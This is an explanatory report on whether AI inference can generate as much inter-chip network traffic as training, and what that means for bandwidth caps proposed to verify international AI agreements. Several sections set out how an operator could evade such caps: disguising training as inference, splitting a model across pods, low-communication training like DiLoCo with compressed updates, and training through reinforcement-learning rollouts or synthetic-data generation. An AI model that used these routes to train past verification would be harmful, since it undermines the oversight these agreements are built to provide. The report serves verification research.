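# Can AI inference produce as much network traffic as training?

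## The assumption and why it matters

AI chips are mainly used for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both send data over the network that connects the chips, but training is assumed to send far more. Several proposals for international AI agreements rely on this assumption. They would cap the network bandwidth between groups of chips so that an operator could keep serving users but could not practically train a large new model.

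If inference traffic means only prompts and answers, published estimates suggest that training produces roughly a hundred thousand times as much traffic, or more. But companies that serve models on a large scale split the work of a single answer across many machines, which send each other intermediate results much larger than the answer. This extra traffic shows up in measurements taken at the edge of a server but not in those taken at the edge of the building.

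### Training and inference

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of a word in English prose, according to the newsletter jamwithai. The model converts each token into a list of a few thousand numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer uses its weights, the numbers the model learned during training, to compute a new list from the one it receives. These intermediate lists are called activations. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights.

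Training adjusts a model's weights in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the layers, compare the model's predictions with the real next tokens, and then work backwards to compute a gradient for every weight, which is a number that shows how the error would change if that weight changed. They then use the gradients to update the weights. A full set of gradients has as many entries as the model has weights, so it is a lot of data to send over a network.

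Inference does not change the model's weights. Text generation has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in one parallel step, as an article in ACM Queue describes. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, called the attention keys and values. The chips store these in a KV cache so they don't have to recompute them for every new token. Machine Learning Mastery's *Using a Transformer Model from Training to Inference* treats this caching as one of the basic differences from training. The cache is filled during prefill, then read and extended during decode. If the same chips handle both phases, the cache stays where it is. Some operators run the two phases on different machines (prefill-decode separation,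 which engineers usually call disaggregation), and then the cache has to cross the network.

A model copy is one complete set of a model's weights, held on a single chip or, for large models, spread across many chips that work together. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers contain multiple sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Most weights are unused for any given token, but the chips must hold all of them in memory.

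Engineers have four common ways of dividing the work among chips:

- Data parallelism runs many model copies at once, each on its own share of the data. In training, the copies combine their gradients after each step, an exchange called gradient synchronisation.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the arithmetic inside each layer into pieces and gives every chip a piece. The chips have to combine their partial results layer after layer, so they need very fast links.
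- Pipeline parallelism deals out the layers in order, the first few to one group of chips, the next few to another. Activations pass from group to group, and in training gradients flow back the other way.
- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. Each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

Only data parallelism creates traffic between copies of a model. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism create traffic within a copy, and both training and inference use them.

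Network engineers usually quote speeds in bits per second, while file sizes are given in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link rated at 400 gigabits per second (400 Gb/s) carries at most 50 gigabytes per second (50 GB/s). Confusing b with B makes an estimate wrong by a factor of eight.

### Why anyone would count bytes

The fullest example of an agreement that needs to distinguish training from inference is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Running existing models would remain legal. Scher and colleagues regard this as an incentive to join, because a country could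 keep using its AI chips for as long as inspectors could confirm that the use was harmless. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility.

Inspectors in such a facility need some way to tell a chip that is serving customers from one that is training. The tools in Article VII of the draft include restrictions on the bandwidth and latency between chips, with the stated purpose of separating permitted inference from prohibited training. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to power the chips off. An unreliable traffic test could therefore force a compliant operator to shut down its whole service.

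MIRI is not alone in this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, five of which include bandwidth or latency restrictions.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out one advantage of a bandwidth restriction: a regulator can check it without access to the algorithms, weights or data, which are what AI companies and governments most want to keep secret. The alternatives require more access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures all traffic in and out of a data centre and stores a timestamped digital fingerprint of it, so the operator can later show that its declared workloads match the record. Other schemes have a verifier rerun a sample of the work on a separate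 cluster, which both sides must trust with the weights and the users' data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a different approach, a classifier that learned to recognise training from more than 1,400 labelled records of chip activity. Of the 93 training workloads in that dataset, 59 were disguised as inference or as something other than machine learning. The classifier addresses the same problem as bandwidth limits, but it relies on a learned pattern, whereas a bandwidth limit also physically slows the forbidden training.

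A byte counter cannot distinguish inference on an approved model from inference on a banned one, and even traffic volumes alone might reveal something about the models in use. These defects seem tolerable for an agreement that mainly aims to stop large new training runs.

### From the "Fixed Set" to interconnect limits

The idea started as a hardware proposal. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described a Fixed Set, a small group of AI chips with fast links among themselves and very restricted communication with anything outside. Such a group is now usually called a pod. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explained how it might work. Each chip would be authorised in advance to connect only to the other chips in its pod, would test itself for unauthorised changes,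 and would stop working if it found any. But chips in large clusters break down fairly often, and a permanently fixed set makes them awkward to replace. As an alternative, O'Gara and colleagues suggested an adjustable cap, which a regulator could raise or lower according to what a particular owner is allowed to do.

Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chip to the network. Their version, the interconnect limit, caps bandwidth across a pod's boundary, and an operator could retrofit it to chips already in use. Special networking equipment would keep each pod's outside connection very slow (they suggest 1 Mb/s as an illustration), with a physical switch for the occasions when a pod needs full speed, such as loading a new model. Cameras and random inspections would confirm the switch's position. The cap was meant to make large training runs about a hundred times slower, so that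 they would still be possible but nobody would bother.

Security researchers have similarly suggested limiting uploads from a data centre so that stealing the weights would take a very long time. Scher and Thiergart note that preventing theft and preventing distributed training call for different limits. If gradients take ten hours to cross the boundary, distributed training is probably hopeless, but a thief can wait that long.

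In July 2026 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), which tested interconnect limits on real hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured training and inference on two servers with four GPUs in total and found, as expected, that training produced more traffic. They also tested image and video generation, because Scher and Thiergart had been unsure whether a cap would leave enough bandwidth for such large outputs. They report that Amodo built a prototype at the same time that limits bandwidth at the level of a server tray, and that Anthropic's security measures already include bandwidth limits meant to stop weight theft. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* keeps the capped pods and adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, so that an evader cannot easily pass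 data from one particular pod to another. This design also needs no access to weights or unencrypted user data, and it assumes that serving requires little bandwidth between pods.

### The assumption, stated exactly

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's claim concerns traffic between copies of a model. They write that "inference does not require copies of the model to talk to each other". People often shorten the assumption to "training uses more bandwidth than inference", which is too loose to test because both can keep the links inside a copy very busy. In large-scale pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, each copy calculates gradients from its own share of the data and has to exchange them with the other copies. In serving, each copy receives and returns tokens independently of the others. A pod that holds a whole copy can therefore be nearly cut off from its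 neighbours and still answer users, but it can no longer train with them efficiently.

Training needs far more bandwidth than inference because it repeatedly sends a number for every weight in the model across the boundary, while inference sends token identifiers of about two bytes each. For the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Scher and Thiergart calculated that ordinary data-parallel training needs about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of inference.

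They also considered an evader who spreads one model's layers over many pods, so that activations cross the boundary instead of gradients. The gap then shrinks to a factor that they put at no less than a thousand, because a token's activations are much larger than the token. The calculation was about cheating, but it applies equally to honest serving. If an operator draws the boundary through the middle of a model copy, inference also sends activations across it, and the gap loses at least three of its six orders of magnitude.

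The assumption holds only if the boundary encloses a complete model copy and that copy handles each request from beginning to end by itself. Lucid Computing builds both conditions into its design. Its reference pod is a rack of 72 GPUs with enough memory for a model of six trillion weights, and it concludes that such a pod needs no traffic with other pods during inference beyond requests and responses. That conclusion is reasonable for the pod it describes, but it is less clear that companies serve their models this way. Baseten, a company that sells inference services, lists several production techniques, including separate prefill and decode engines, spreading a model over more GPUs, and routing requests according to where a useful KV cache already sits. It says these are worthwhile only when a large number of GPUs, often several servers' worth, run the same model. The operators with the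 most reason to break the conditions are therefore the biggest ones, which are also the ones that would matter most to an agreement.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a "big unknown" whether any production cases break the assumption, and they say that inference at frontier labs could have a larger traffic footprint (the average bytes per second that a workload sends across a stated boundary) than anything they ran. Their models fitted on one or two GPUs, whereas production clusters often use dozens spread over many servers, and their tests did not account for serving optimisations such as KV caching. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about prompts and answers, but almost none about the traffic that large-scale serving adds.

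It is also uncertain how much network traffic training needs. Low-communication training lets copies of a model synchronise rarely or exchange compressed updates, and some forms of training consist mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many outputs, called rollouts, and a scoring process turns them into a training signal. Updating the weights is a small part of the work. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem if developers used most of their computing power to generate synthetic training data. An interconnect limit would not slow this, because generating the data produces the same kind of network traffic as other inference.

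An error about how much traffic inference produces would also affect the limit on training. Under the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, an operator who can show that its inference has unusually high communication needs may negotiate a higher cap. The operator could then use the extra bandwidth for training too. In Lucid Computing's calculations, the slowdown that the cap imposes on illicit training is inversely proportional to the bandwidth allowed, so a cap ten times higher leaves a tenth of the slowdown.

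## Choosing where to measure and in what unit

Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* that serving language models now uses network capacity "at a scale comparable to training". Their text is a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, by engineers from Cisco, Huawei and Apple among others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, by contrast, measured about 1 GB/s for training and 10 KB/s for inference, a 100,000-fold difference.

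Both groups count bytes at the edge of a server, but for different workloads. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's models fitted inside one server, while Calabria and colleagues consider models spread over a dozen servers, with prefill and decode on separate machines. Calabria and colleagues describe a test method and make the comparison in passing, so it is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Still, the amount of inference traffic depends on where the boundary is drawn and whether a whole copy of the model fits inside it.

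### The levels of the network

A GPU in a large installation belongs to several nested groups, and it usually has less bandwidth to GPUs outside each group than to those inside. The traditional building block is a server with eight GPUs, joined by very fast links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. Network cards connect the server to other servers. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives one-way bandwidths for the H100 generation of chips of 450 GB/s per GPU inside the server and 50 GB/s per GPU between servers.

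In newer installations, this drop occurs at the edge of the rack rather than the edge of the server. In a reference design from NVIDIA (2025), a rack holds 18 trays, each a small server with four GPUs, and NVLink joins all 72 GPUs. The comparison table in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists this generation of NVLink at 1.8 TB/s per GPU. That figure combines both directions, so a GPU can send 900 GB/s to the other GPUs in its rack. To reach another rack, it has a single 400 Gb/s network card, which carries 50 GB/s each way.

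Eight racks make up one unit of 576 GPUs, and the design scales to 128 racks (9,216 GPUs) or more. All the GPUs can use their full 50 GB/s at the same time, sending to any rack. Larger sites provide less bandwidth between distant racks. Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs joins racks into zones, zones into buildings, and buildings to each other. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between zones can carry only 1/2.8 of what the GPUs below them could send at once, and that the same ratio applies between buildings. With 50 GB/s cards, that would leave each GPU about 18 GB/s when all of them send together. Latency also grows with distance. It is 7 times higher between racks in a zone than within a rack, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings.

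Much less data crosses the edge of the site. Network engineers call traffic in and out of a data centre north-south, and traffic among its own machines east-west. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that 256 GPUs serving a language model produce less than 1 Gb/s of north-south traffic, and 200,000 GPUs about 600 Gb/s. The second estimate works out to less than 0.4 MB/s per GPU, while each GPU's network card can carry 50 GB/s. Cankaya also calculates costs for a hundred times as much traffic, and even that would use less than a thousandth of the cards' capacity.

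The pod in an interconnect limit does not have to match any of these levels. Scher and Thiergart's example pod has 128 GPUs, which is sixteen 8-GPU servers or a little under two 72-GPU racks. The network has no existing boundary at that size, so the limiter has to create one.

A group of GPUs also connects to more than one outside network. Each tray in NVIDIA's design has four cards for the network between racks, plus two more that connect it to storage and to a management network. Internet access runs over the management network, so prompts arrive there, while weights come from storage and gradients travel between racks. A counter on only one of these networks can miss an entire type of traffic. Calabria and colleagues measure from network card to network card and leave out the links inside a server. In a 72-GPU rack, a counter on the network cards also misses NVLink traffic between trays,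 even though it passes from one server to another.

### Which flows cross which boundary

In the table below, "yes" means ordinary designs send the flow across that boundary, "sometimes" means only particular designs do, and "no" means sending it across is impractical. A cluster here means all the machines that share one network between racks, and a site may contain several clusters.

| Flow | Server edge | Rack edge | Pod edge (about 128 GPUs) | Cluster edge | Site edge |
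|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KV cache | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Expert traffic | yes | yes | sometimes | no | no |
| Weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradients | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes |

How far a flow can travel depends largely on how long the chips can wait for it. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, estimate that data parallelism tolerates delays of several hundred milliseconds, pipeline parallelism tens of milliseconds, expert parallelism a few milliseconds, and tensor parallelism only tens of microseconds. According to Si and colleagues, Meta arranges its training in the same order, with tensor parallelism on the fastest links, expert and pipeline parallelism next, and data parallelism at the outermost level. Data parallelism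 exchanges gradients, so this very large flow is also the one that operators can most easily send a long way.

A busy inference service may send more traffic across the site edge than a large training run, the reverse of the usual comparison. A training run inside one data centre keeps its gradients there, and Fressancourt and colleagues point out that such training does not need to use the internet, whereas serving users does. An inspector who measured traffic only at the edge would therefore learn a lot about the number of customers but very little about training, unless the operator had split the training between sites.

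A counter at the server edge, by contrast, can record every flow in the table, but volume alone may not separate expert traffic from gradients. Measuring at the boundary of one model copy avoids this, because expert traffic stays inside and gradients must cross. A KV cache also crosses that boundary if prefill and decode run in different pods.

### What sets the size of a pod

A pod needs at least enough memory for one copy of the model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at two bytes per weight. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, so the model does not fit on one server, and users' KV caches need memory as well. Scher and Thiergart estimate a minimum of around ten chips for the best models of 2024.

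Efficiency is a reason to spread a model over more chips. During decode, each chip has to read its share of the weights from memory at every step, which takes about as long for one request as for many. Choi and colleagues note that when a chip handles few requests at once, moving data limits its speed more than arithmetic does. With more chips, each has fewer weights to read and more room for KV caches, so it can process more requests together.

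Scher and Thiergart based their figure of 128 on training, since Meta used 128 GPUs per model copy for most of its work on Llama 3.1 405B. They expected serving to benefit from groups of about that size too, and DeepSeek does use such groups. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's published set-up for its V3 and R1 models, in which each prefill unit covers four 8-GPU servers and each decode unit covers 18 servers, or 144 GPUs. The model's 671 billion weights would fit in two servers at one byte each. A pod of 128 GPUs would split DeepSeek's decode unit and send its expert traffic across the pod boundary.

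The argument for keeping pods small is that an interconnect limit doesn't affect training done entirely inside one pod. This matters more with each generation of chips. NVIDIA rates its current 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second for training with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that rate, one rack would reach 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training, in about 23 days. A pod of 128 H100s would need nearly four months at the same precision and efficiency. A rule that only counted chips would class the rack as safer than the H100 pod, even though the rack is much faster.

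Racks are also joining more chips. The group that shares fast links has grown from 8 GPUs to 72, and Cankaya expects a version with 576. Google's groups of its own AI chips, which it also calls pods, can exceed 9,000 chips. Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one of these groups without crossing any links between pods.

Models are growing too, which sends traffic back across the rack boundary. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory. NVIDIA uses a model with 2 trillion weights for some of its inference comparisons and one with 10 trillion for a training comparison. At one byte per weight, the larger model would fill about half the rack's memory. At two bytes, it would take 20 TB and leave almost no room for KV caches, so each copy would need a second rack. A rack edge that separates training from inference well for today's models may therefore split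 a single copy of a model a generation later.

### Units, directions and averages

Scher and Thiergart's example of a cap is 1 Mb/s for a pod of 128 GPUs, or about 1 KB/s per GPU. The limit that worked in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment was 1 MB/s for a server with two GPUs, or 500 KB/s per GPU. Although 1 Mb/s and 1 MB/s look similar, the second limit is 512 times higher per GPU, because a byte is 8 bits and the pod has 64 times as many GPUs as the server.

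Bytes per second per GPU is the better unit for comparing workloads of different sizes. A limit, on the other hand, applies to a whole pod. Specifications often give neither figure directly. For a tray in NVIDIA's GB200 design, with four GPUs and four 400 Gb/s cards for the network between racks, the conversion is:

- 4 cards × 400 Gb/s = 1,600 Gb/s per tray
- 1,600 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 200 GB/s per tray
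- 200 GB/s ÷ 4 GPUs = 50 GB/s per GPU, in each direction

Bits and bytes are easy to confuse. StorageReview's table lists the older rack's network card at 800 Gb/s and the newer one at 1.6 TB/s. The newer figure is presumably in terabits, since NVIDIA gives only 0.45 TB/s per GPU for all networking outside the rack. *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) requires test reports to state whether they use bits or bytes. It also defines "bus bandwidth", a common figure in GPU benchmarks, which testers calculate from the amount of data and the time taken. The fixed formula they use ignores the route the data took, so bus bandwidth cannot replace a count of the bytes that crossed the cable.

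Counting traffic in both directions instead of one can double a figure. NVIDIA's 0.45 TB/s is the sum of both directions, so a GPU can send at most 225 GB/s. Estimates of training traffic also differ in this way. Scher and Thiergart give a separate figure for each direction, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin add the bytes sent to the bytes received. Separate figures are usually more useful because some traffic flows mostly one way. Loading a model brings data into a pod and sends almost nothing out, and a KV cache goes from the prefill machines to the decode machines. Gradients go both ways in similar amounts, but so does expert traffic, which also occurs during inference, as each token's activations go out and the results come back. Balanced traffic is therefore not proof of training.

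The averaging window also matters, because a long one hides short bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic every 15 seconds and averaged the samples over five minutes. Their graphs show training as a flat line at about 2 GB/s, although the servers were exchanging data in short bursts at close to the full speed of the link. Suppose a GPU sends at its link's full speed of 50 GB/s for one second and then sends nothing for the rest of a five-minute window. The average is 50 GB ÷ 300 s, or about 0.17 GB/s, so the link looks almost idle, at a third of one per cent of its capacity.

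An average is enough to compare how much data two workloads move, but it does not show whether a cap would disrupt a service. A cap of 0.17 GB/s would stretch that one-second transfer to five minutes. Calabria and colleagues describe KV cache transfers as bursts of this kind, which begin when a machine finishes reading a prompt, while the user is still waiting for the first word of the answer. An operator therefore needs to record averages and also peaks, measured over windows short enough to show the bursts.

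The measurement must also last long enough to catch rare events. Calabria and colleagues recommend at least 60 seconds for a throughput test, after a warm-up of at least 10 seconds, and 24 hours for an endurance test. A one-minute test could easily miss model loading, which was the only part of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's inference runs that exceeded their 1 MB/s limit.

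## Estimating the traffic of a training run

An interconnect limit works by slowing gradient synchronisation, so an estimate of training traffic starts with that exchange. According to *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025), tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism send data in both the forward and backward passes, while data parallelism sends data only in the backward pass, when the chips compute gradients. Inference has no backward pass, so a serving cluster should send no gradients, however busy it is.

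### Gradient synchronisation

In each step of data-parallel training, every model copy sends out one gradient per weight and receives the average over all copies. In each direction, therefore:

traffic per copy = number of weights × bytes per gradient ÷ step time

Scher and Thiergart worked through this for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming 16-bit gradients and one copy per pod of 128 GPUs:

- 405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 GB per step
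- 810 GB ÷ 6.2 s = 131 GB/s per pod
- 131 GB/s ÷ 128 GPUs = about 1 GB/s per GPU

Few developers publish a step time, but anyone who knows the batch size and the speed of the chips can calculate it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the main stage of training used 16,384 GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. They held 128 copies of the model, and each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. Each step therefore processed 16.8 million tokens and required 4.1 × 10^19 operations, which would take the GPUs 6.2 seconds.

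Putting this step time into the traffic formula makes the number of weights cancel out:

traffic per GPU = bytes per gradient × operations per second per GPU ÷ (6 × tokens per copy per step)

For Llama this is 2 × 4 × 10^14 ÷ (6 × 131,072), again about 1 GB/s. A model twice as large has twice as many gradients to send, but on the same chips each step also takes twice as long, so the traffic per second stays the same. This helps explain why Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic of the same order with far smaller models on two servers. An inspector can therefore estimate gradient traffic without knowing the size of the model, which the operator may want to keep secret.

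For mixture-of-experts models, the result has to be multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights, because every weight has a gradient but each token is processed with only some of the weights. Lucid Computing bases its calculations on a model with 6 trillion weights, of which about 400 billion are active for each token. Training such a model would generate 15 times as much gradient traffic per GPU as training a dense model with the same chips and the same number of tokens per copy.

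### What the estimate leaves out

Scher and Thiergart assumed that a central server collects the gradients and returns the average, so each pod sends one full set and receives one. Large clusters more often use a ring, in which each copy of the model passes partial sums to its neighbour, and the averages are then passed around the ring too. With D copies, each sends 2(D − 1)/D times the size of the gradients. For 128 copies, that is almost twice what each would send to a central server, or about 2 GB/s per GPU.

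Scher and Thiergart also assumed two bytes per gradient, although Meta exchanged gradients as four-byte (32-bit) numbers to keep the training numerically stable. They knew that their figure differed from the actual run and expected developers to solve the stability problem. Both simplifications make the estimate too low, which suits their purpose of testing whether a gap between training and inference would survive pessimistic assumptions.

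Training text adds almost no traffic, at 45 KB/s per pod. Operators also save copies of the training state, called checkpoints, in case of a breakdown. These add more traffic, but in bursts and on the storage network. Meta's storage system had a peak speed of 7 TB/s, so 16,384 GPUs writing at once could average at most 0.4 GB/s each.

The estimate also excludes pipeline and expert traffic, because it assumes that the pod's boundary encloses exactly one copy.

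### Batch size, precision and chip speed

Gradient traffic is inversely proportional to the number of tokens each copy of the model processes between exchanges. When Meta used 8,192 GPUs and 64 copies, each copy processed 262,144 tokens per step, which gives 0.55 GB/s per GPU under Scher and Thiergart's assumptions. Meta then doubled the number of GPUs and copies but kept the batch the same, so each copy processed half as many tokens per step and the traffic per GPU nearly doubled.

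An operator can cut traffic by enlarging the batch, but there is a practical limit. Beyond a certain size, extra tokens in a batch improve the model less than they would in a separate step, so the run wastes computation. This limit is lower early in training. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens for stability and doubled the size twice during training. If 128 copies of the model had split a batch of the initial size, each GPU would have sent about 4 GB/s.

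The size of a copy matters for the same reason. In the last stage of training, Meta taught Llama to handle sequences of 131,072 tokens, and each copy occupied 2,048 GPUs. Each of the eight copies processed about 2 million tokens per step, so gradient traffic across the edge of a copy was at most about 60 MB/s per GPU. Google's traffic between copies may be similarly low. Lockwood's *multicluster training* describes how Google puts one model copy in each of its largest groups of chips and runs data parallelism between the groups, within and across data centres. An inspector who measured only at the edge of such a group would see much less traffic per chip than the 1 GB/s in the Llama example, even though the training was conventional.

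Sending each gradient in two bytes instead of four halves the traffic, and using one byte halves it again. Faster chips increase the traffic per second because they finish each step sooner. Lucid Computing assumes that a GPU in a current 72-GPU rack sustains 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, ten times the rate in Meta's run. At that speed, each GPU would send about 5 GB/s even with one-byte gradients and the same number of tokens per copy. Estimates based on 2024 hardware are therefore likely to be too low for newer chips using the same training method.

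### Fully sharded training

Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory, since every copy stores the same weights, gradients and optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust its updates). Fully sharded training divides this material among the copies. Each GPU permanently stores only a slice, collects the other weights it needs before using them, and afterwards sends each gradient only to the GPU responsible for that weight. With many copies, the traffic in each direction is approximately:

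traffic per copy = number of weights × (bytes per gradient + k × bytes per weight) ÷ step time

Here k is the number of times the GPUs collect the weights in each step. It is 2 if they discard the weights after the forward pass and collect them again for the backward pass, and 1 if they keep them. Meta kept them, specifically to avoid the extra traffic. If the GPUs collected 16-bit weights once per step and exchanged 32-bit gradients once, each weight accounted for 6 bytes instead of the 2 in Scher and Thiergart's estimate:

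- 405 billion weights × 6 bytes = 2.43 TB per step
- 2.43 TB ÷ 6.2 s = about 390 GB/s per copy
- 390 GB/s ÷ 128 GPUs = about 3 GB/s per GPU

This is probably closer to what a counter would have recorded in Meta's cluster. It is also compatible with the network Meta built. Each GPU had a 50 GB/s connection, but the links between blocks of 3,072 GPUs could carry only a seventh of what the GPUs below them could send, or about 7 GB/s per GPU.

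Si and colleagues note that data-parallel and fully sharded exchanges carry large volumes, but training often overlaps them with computation. For example, a GPU can collect the weights for the next layer while it works on the current one. Under a tight bandwidth cap, the transfers take too long to overlap fully. Lucid Computing calculates that if a model of 60 trillion weights were sharded across many racks, each rack would need to collect 120 TB per step. At its proposed cap of 125 MB/s per rack, this would take 11 days, while the computation for the step would take about nine seconds.

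These figures apply only if the sharding extends across the boundary. An operator can instead shard each copy of the model among the GPUs of one server or rack and synchronise only gradients between copies. The GPUs then collect weights only from inside the boundary, so the basic gradient formula applies again.

### Pipeline parallelism

If one copy occupies several pods, each token's activations cross every boundary between them, and a list of gradients of the same length comes back. A pipeline of S pods has S − 1 internal boundaries, so each token causes 2(S − 1) crossings. Averaged over the pods, the traffic in each direction is:

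traffic per GPU = 2(S − 1) × list length × bytes per number × operations per second per GPU ÷ (6 × active weights)

In Llama 3.1 405B, the lists of activations have 16,384 entries, or about 33 KB at two bytes each. If an operator split each copy of the model between two pods of 64 GPUs, activations would add about 11 MB/s per GPU, around one per cent of the gradient traffic. Meta's pipeline had 16 stages, each on one 8-GPU server. For traffic at the edge of each server, the formula gives about 160 MB/s per GPU. Meta's servers each handled several separate groups of layers, which would make the figure higher.

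Batch size does not appear in this formula because every token has to cross every boundary, however many are grouped together. A deeper split raises the traffic. More weights for the same list length lower it, because each token then needs more computation between crossings.

Activations replace gradients completely only when the whole cluster trains a single copy of the model, because matching pipeline stages of different copies have to exchange gradients. Meta's long-sequence training stage would have produced both flows at the edge of a 128-GPU pod, since each pipeline stage occupied 128 GPUs. Activations would have accounted for roughly 150 MB/s per GPU and gradients for 60 MB/s, so an estimate based on gradients alone would have missed most of the traffic.

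### Low-communication training

The formulas so far assume that copies synchronise at every step, which is not true of a family of methods called DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training). A team led by Arthur Douillard introduced DiLoCo in 2023 to train one model in several distant data centres without building very fast links between them.

DiLoCo has an inner and an outer loop. All copies of the model begin with the same weights. Each copy takes H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own data without contacting the others, so their weights drift apart. Each copy then subtracts its current weights from its starting weights to get an outer gradient, which summarises what it learned over those steps. The copies average their outer gradients and take one outer step, in which a separate optimizer applies the average to the shared starting weights. This optimizer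 also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this outer step works much better than simply averaging the weights.

An outer gradient has as many entries as an ordinary gradient, but the copies exchange it H times less often:

traffic per copy = number of weights × bytes per entry after compression ÷ (H × step time)

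This reduces the average but not the peak, because each exchange still involves a full set of numbers at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different steps while training continues. Douillard and colleagues use 24 fragments and exchange each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is exchanged at every step. A counter at the boundary would then record a low, steady flow instead of occasional large bursts.

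The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets the copies run at different speeds. A central program collects fragments from whichever copies are ready and returns the updated weights. The main aim is to keep training going when chips fail, but the bandwidth savings remain.

Compression reduces the remaining traffic. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, Douillard and colleagues cut each entry of the outer gradient from 16 bits to 4, and the model's error rose by only 0.09 per cent. At 2 bits it rose by 32 per cent, which they considered unacceptable.

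*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) did use 2-bit values successfully, with a different method. Each participant sent only the 64 largest entries from each block of 4,096 and added whatever it left out to its next update, so small changes accumulated until they were large enough to send. Each entry sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position. The total is 64 × 14 bits per block, which is 146 times less than sending all 4,096 entries at 32 bits, or 73 times less than at 16 bits.

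### The published runs

The table lists the largest low-communication runs of 2025 and 2026, with INTELLECT-1 from 2024 for comparison. The benchmark scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the three internet-trained models the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Run | Weights | Steps between exchanges | Network | Evidence on quality |
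|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | about 100 | internet | MMLU 32.7%, against 41.7% for LLaMA-2-7B |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1, with compressed updates | internet | MMLU 24.2% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 24 | 2–5 Gb/s between US regions | compared with conventional training only up to 9 billion weights |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 30 | internet | MMLU 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B |

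Google's experiments provide the best evidence on quality, because they compare the two training methods on the same models and data. At 9 billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 per cent on text benchmarks, against 67.8 per cent for conventional training. On image benchmarks, it scored 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points lower at all three sizes tested. In the 12-billion-weight run, which tested speed, eight copies in different parts of the United States trained about as fast as eight copies in one data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than twenty times as fast as conventional synchronisation over the same links. However, the conventional version ran without the extra bandwidth that any serious operator would have reserved for it.

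Google also simulated training a 5-billion-weight model across eight data centres. With one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit compression needed 0.84 Gb/s, about 240 times less. With five-second steps, the conventional requirement fell to 40 Gb/s. These figures are the link speeds required, not average traffic.

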